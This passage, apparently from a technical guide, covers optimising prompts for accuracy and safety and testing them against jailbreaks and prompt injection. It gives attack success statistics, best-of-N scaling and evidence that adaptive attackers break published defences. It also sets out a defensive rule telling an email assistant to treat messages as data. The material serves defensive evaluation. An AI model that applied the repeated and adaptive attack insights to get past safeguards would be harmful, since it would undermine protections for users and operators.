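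The jailbreak figures may partly reflect a measurement error. The "mild" filter replaced a reply with a standard refusal whenever the classifier put the probability of harm at 50% or more. The same classifier then judged the final replies and labelled about 90% of them as harmful. If it used the same 50% threshold both times, the replies it labelled harmful must have been standard refusals. The classifier reads the request along with the reply, so it may have flagged the jailbreak itself. Reading a few of the "successful" attacks would have shown whether this happened.

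### When instructions interfere

Even with a good rule for combining scores, it can be hard to write one prompt that serves several goals. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) used TextGrad to optimise a prompt for a judge that rated news summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They measured success by how well the judge's ratings correlated with those of human experts. With Qwen3 models, 6 of their 10 set-ups never beat the starting prompt, which just asked for a rating from 1 to 5.

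One of the two causes they identified was that advice became vague when a single model call had to criticise the prompt on all four criteria. Another model rated how closely each piece of advice focused on one criterion, and the average rating fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10.

The other problem appeared when Darshan and Divekar combined instructions that worked well separately. Prompts optimised for a single criterion reached an average correlation of 0.305. When they put the best instruction for each of the four criteria in one prompt, the correlation fell to 0.220, below the starting prompt's 0.284. They suspect that the longest instructions drew attention away from the others, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four.

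The problem was smaller with a stronger model, DeepSeek v4. All four ways of optimising the criteria together improved on the starting prompt, and the best reached 0.429, compared with 0.403 for separate prompts. The separate prompts still gained more because they started much lower. Each set-up ran only three times, and the goals were rating criteria, not accuracy and refusal. Even so, the results suggest writing the feedback on accuracy and on refusal in separate calls, as SoS does, and testing the merged prompt as a whole. A long list of safety rules could weaken a short task instruction in the same way.

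Another way to avoid interference is to give each goal its own prompt. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, had a coding agent rewrite the whole program around a model, including its prompts and the number of calls. The search maximised

accuracy + λₛ · safety − λₜ · tokens

where λₛ and λₜ set the weights on safety and cost. They tested safety with requests that are fine for most people but dangerous for a particular user, such as buying tequila for someone with hepatitis. Half the safety score came from refusing these requests and half from helping an ordinary user with similar ones.

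MoMHa scored 0.781 on safety, compared with 0.747 for TextGrad, 0.669 for GEPA, 0.641 for MIPROv2, 0.637 for APE and 0.573 for OPRO. A plain step-by-step reasoning prompt scored 0.642. An earlier program search that optimised only accuracy scored 0.569, but it used a default program on the safety requests without any search. Its 21-point gap with MoMHa therefore does not show the effect of adding safety to the objective.

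Mukherjee and Tanjim also found that pursuing all the goals at once worked better than optimising accuracy first and then cutting tokens. Average accuracy was 0.539 instead of 0.520, and safety was 0.781 instead of 0.735. But MoMHa writes a separate program for each type of task, so its maths accuracy and safety score come from different prompts, and the experiment cannot show whether one prompt could achieve both.

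### Where accuracy and refusal conflict

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the conflict usually expected from methods that change a model's weights. Training hard for safety can make a model refuse harmless requests, while training for usefulness can make it less safe. The prompt experiments suggest that the size of this conflict depends mainly on the task.

Accuracy and refusal conflict little in a narrow task with a fixed set of answers. Harmful requests are outside such a task, so a prompt that keeps the model on the task also keeps it from helping an attacker. On sentiment, the most accurate of the five prompts that SoS returned also had perfect security. On animal taxonomy, the prompt with perfect security was 2 points less accurate than the most accurate prompt, which failed on only one of the 150 security queries.

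The results for the other SoS tasks are less clear. For questions about the colours of objects, one prompt had 0.90 accuracy and 0.98 security, and another had 0.93 for both. For questions about ambiguous pronouns, one prompt had 0.68 accuracy and 0.96 security, and another had 0.71 and 0.89. These accuracy differences are small enough to be chance. Only orthography showed a large loss of security, and a prompt almost as accurate as the best one avoided most of that loss. However, SoS ranked these finalists by their combined score, which removes prompts that do badly on either goal and can make the conflict between accuracy and security look smaller than it is.

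For agents that read untrusted text, accuracy and safety can improve together, because an agent that follows a planted instruction has stopped doing what the user asked. On one TravelPlanner request, the first run had a task score of 0.65 and a risk of 0.90. An edit meant to improve the task score raised it to 0.975 and cut the risk to 0.23. An edit meant to improve safety reached the same task score but cut the risk only to 0.30. However, the two goals conflict when either is pursued to the extreme. Choosing the safest run for every request lowered Gemma's task score to 0.650, below the 0.748 it achieved without any search.

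A model can sometimes avoid the conflict between refusing dangerous requests and helping with harmless ones by using more of the information it has. In the MoMHa experiment, the winning program checked the user's profile before considering the request. It refused more of the dangerous requests and helped with more of the harmless ones than step-by-step reasoning alone did. An instruction to be more cautious would probably have improved only the refusals.

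The conflict is likely to be greatest when the task covers dangerous subjects. An assistant for security engineers has to explain how attacks work, and it will do its job worse if the prompt makes it refuse to discuss exploits. None of these experiments tested one prompt on a task like that, so they probably underestimate how severe the conflict can be.

A developer can see how much the selection rule matters by comparing the most accurate prompt with the one that refuses the most attacks without over-refusing. Almost any reasonable rule will do if the differences are within the noise, but if they are large, it is worth looking at all the finalists before setting a weight or a floor. A floor must also allow for chance variation. Han and Kim's selection gate did not, and it rejected every optimised prompt on HotpotQA.

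## Testing an optimised prompt against attackers

A prompt chosen by a defensive search has done well against the attacks used in that search. Real attackers will use other attacks, and can change the ones that fail. The developer needs a separate test to measure how well the prompt resists these attacks, and has to plan part of it before the search begins.

### The procedure

1. Decide what counts as a harmful reply, which model version and settings to use, and how much lost accuracy or extra over-refusal would be acceptable. A developer who settles these points after seeing the results can easily choose whatever makes the new prompt look good.
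2. Set aside whole families of attacks before the search starts, so that the test does not contain near copies of attacks from the search. With five families, the developer can run the search five times and leave out a different family each time. This shows which kinds of attack the resulting prompts fail to cover.
3. Run the starting prompt and the optimised prompt on the same items, with the same number of attempts. A well-trained model may refuse most attacks under any prompt, so a low ASR alone is not evidence that the search helped. A short handwritten safety instruction is worth adding to the comparison, because it is the cheapest alternative to a search.
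4. Measure task accuracy, ASR and over-refusal for every prompt in the comparison. A prompt can improve any one of them by making another worse.
5. Repeat the search with several seeds and test each winner. One good result may be luck, and the AgentDojo pilot had to withdraw its ranking of optimisers after adding two seeds.
6. Make many attempts at each harmful request, because an attacker can keep trying after a refusal.
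7. Have people and automated tools adjust their attacks to the optimised prompt. A fixed set of attacks shows only how the prompt handles methods that existed before it.
8. Test again after any change to the model or the prompt, since either can undo the protection.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time if any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time according to a judge model that also checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 cases, one of the models had simply translated the request back into English.

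The number of attempts also matters. In the same experiments, one attack led another by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 replies per request and the other had one. When each had at most five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues had also changed how the first attack searched for wordings, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

Several sets of harmless requests are useful for testing a prompt as well as for searching for one. When Qi and colleagues used a safety prompt with Qwen3-8B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 31% to 54% on OR-Bench but fell slightly on OKTest, from 9.7% to 8.3%. A developer who tested only on OKTest would have thought that the prompt made the model less cautious.

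A developer who runs the optimiser with several random seeds and keeps the prompt with the lowest attack success rate should test that prompt again on new attacks, because its low score may be partly luck.

Searching for a new prompt after a change of model may not be enough to protect the new model. *Robust Prompt Optimization* (RPO) reported large reductions in attack success rate for several models, but *Defensive Prompt Patch* tested an RPO string made specifically for Starling-7B, an open model, and found little protection. The success rate fell from 100% to 78% for one attack and from 99% to 98% for another. Commercial models can also change without an announcement, so it makes sense to rerun a small part of the test on a schedule.

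### What a low attack success rate means

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true ASR may still be well above zero. When each attack has an independent probability π of success, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical studies in which no patient has a particular side effect. For 100 trials without a success, the limit is 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, so lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 such trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

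The same calculation applies to published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true attack success rate could still be about 2.3%.

A rate of 1% or 3% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt at a request succeeds with independent probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

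1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At p = 2.95%, the highest rate consistent with a test in which all 100 attacks failed, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 23 attempts.

Both formulas assume independence, which is rarely true. In the test itself, near copies among the attacks make the sample less informative. If the 100 attacks are ten rewordings of each of ten templates, and all the rewordings of a template succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent trials. The upper limit is then 26% instead of 3%.

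Dependence between attempts on the same request usually has the opposite effect, because some requests are much harder to get past a model than others. Here are three ways for the average success rate to be 1% per attempt:

| Success rate per attempt | Requests with a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63% |
| 2% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 43% |
| 100% for one request in 100, 0% for the rest | 1% |

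A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these cases. The developer has to attempt each request several times and count the successes for each one.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this spread with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests with at least one success is approximately

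ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average is again 1% per attempt, but only about 22% of requests have a success within 100 attempts. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so the ASR rises slowly.

If the developer has already measured the ASR at n attempts, there is a simpler estimate:

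ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] · (n/N)^α

For example, if α is 0.4 and attacks succeed on 40% of requests within 100 attempts, they should succeed on about 76% within 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They found that an attack with a lower success rate than another on the first attempt could overtake it by the fifteenth, so ranking attacks by single attempts can be misleading.

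Tests by the security firm Gray Swan show how far real results can be from the independent case. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest from Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*:

| Model | ASR, one attempt | Attempts | Measured ASR | ASR if attempts were independent |
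|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured success rates are all below those predicted for independent attempts, but they still rise steeply with the number of attempts. An attacker with 15 attempts was about six times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as one with a single attempt.

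Sampling many replies to the same request can expose unsafe behaviour, even without an attack. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of their 50 harmful requests once, the judge found no harmful replies. When they sampled 100 replies to each request at a temperature of 0.8, a common default, the judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. In an informal check by hand, the figure was about 42%. Llama 2 is an old model, but the result shows why testing at a temperature of 0 can make a deployed system look safer than it is.

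An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than either formula predicts, because their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their earlier ones.

### Why attackers need a chance to adjust

Let s(p, a) be the share of harmful requests on which attack a works under prompt p. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks 𝒜₀ measures

average over a in 𝒜₀ of s(p, a)

An attacker is looking for

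max over a in 𝒜(p) of s(p, a)

where 𝒜(p) is the set of attacks that someone can find while working against that particular prompt. If this set includes the fixed attacks, the second number can never be lower than the first, and it is often much higher. As with the worst-case objective for a search, one effective attack is enough, but here the attacker can also invent new ones.

The developer chooses p to lower the score on known attacks, but the attacker chooses a after the prompt is in use. Jain, Hartmann and Li point out in *Adaptive Adversaries* that most safety benchmarks use attacks collected before the evaluation. These attacks may have been public for years, and model developers may have trained against them. In that case, the starting and optimised prompts will both look safe, and the test will provide little information about either.

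*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The attackers got past most of the defences, including RPO, nearly every time. RPO had held up in the adaptive tests in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, so a defence can pass one adaptive test and fail a stronger one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that fixed benchmarks often overstate how well defences protect agents from prompt injection.

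In an adaptive test, the testers should therefore try hard to break the defence. They should know the text of the prompt, because a real attacker may be able to extract or guess it. They should also put as much effort into attacking the starting prompt as the optimised one, because tuning attacks only to the optimised prompt would make the comparison unfair to it. A person should check the apparent successes, since an attack may have fooled the judge instead of the task model.

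Automated attacks are easier to repeat than human testing, but they do not replace it. Nasr and colleagues found that human testers succeeded in every case examined, including some in which an automated search failed. In a competition that Dziemian (2026) describes for Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Most developers cannot organise a test of that size, but a few colleagues who spend a day trying to break a prompt may find weaknesses that a benchmark misses.

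The developer can add any successful attacks to the data for the next search. Those attacks then become training examples, so the next test needs new attacks.

If 6,000 independent attacks all fail, the formula puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.05%, but only for attacks like the ones tested. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, says of a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts that this doesn't guarantee it would withstand a more sophisticated attack.

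### Why a high refusal rate is poor evidence of robustness

An audit of 21 open models in May 2026 suggests that developers cannot judge a model's resistance to attack by its general readiness to refuse. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both over-refusal and harmful compliance (the share of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe reply). The correlation between the two was −0.032, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

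Four of the models show how widely the combinations varied on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe replies to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. This can happen if a model reacts mainly to alarming words, because it may then answer a harmful request that is blandly worded.

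The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, however. Across the 22 models in the OR-Bench results that Al Hasan and Biswas list, the correlation is −0.02 with Airavata and about −0.38 without it. Among the other models, those that refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer unsafe replies. But differences in over-refusal still account for only about 14% of the variation in harmful compliance among them, so a high refusal rate would still be a poor guide to how safe a model is.

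The audit also did not measure resistance to attack directly, because it used plain benchmark prompts with no jailbreaks. Its two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (0.356). The result seems to conflict with *SSP-Bench*, which found that models that refused more harmful requests also refused many more borderline harmless ones. The two studies used different models and requests, and the audit credited models for safe answers to harmful prompts as well as for refusals.

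To find the effect of a prompt change, a developer has to compare the old and new prompts on the same model. Differences in training can hide that effect in a correlation across models. Suppose a stricter prompt raises over-refusal from 40% to 45% in model A and cuts harmful compliance from 12% to 8%. In model B, it raises over-refusal from 1% to 5% and cuts harmful compliance from 0.2% to 0.1%. The prompt reduces harmful compliance in both models, but model A still has higher rates of both over-refusal and harmful compliance than model B.

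### What a prompt adds to other defences

A prompt that fails against determined attackers can still be useful. It takes little effort to write and little compute to run, and a developer can change it within minutes when a new attack appears. It needs no retraining, so developers can use it even when they rent a model and cannot change its weights. It can also contain rules that general safety training does not cover, such as which customer records an assistant may discuss.

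In June 2026, Anthropic reported that updates to the system prompt of its claude.ai chat service had largely dealt with some child-safety problems in its new models, while it worked on fixing them through training in later releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt than with no system prompt. Opus 5 already refused most harmful requests, so the prompt supplemented its training.

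An input filter, such as a separate detector, can stop some attacks that the prompt would miss. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks but limited against attackers who adapt. The benefit of combining a prompt and a filter depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If each stops 80% of attacks, 4% get past both when their failures are independent, and 20% when they miss the same ones. The developer should therefore test the complete system with and without the optimised prompt, because testing the prompt alone does not show how much it adds to the system.

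Limits on an agent's permissions can prevent damage even after the model has accepted a planted instruction. Ma and colleagues found that defences which restrict an agent's actions generally resisted attacks better than prompts or filters, although some also stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks.

An agent's environment can affect its resistance to prompt injection more than added safeguards do. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts without extra safeguards, and 57.1% succeeded with them. The two environments differed in more than permissions, so the gap does not measure the effect of permissions alone.

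Willison still advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. For an email assistant, a developer could use the system prompt to tell the model to treat messages as information, not as instructions, and also require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address. The prompt would take almost no effort to add and would stop some attacks. When it failed, the user would still have a chance to stop the email.
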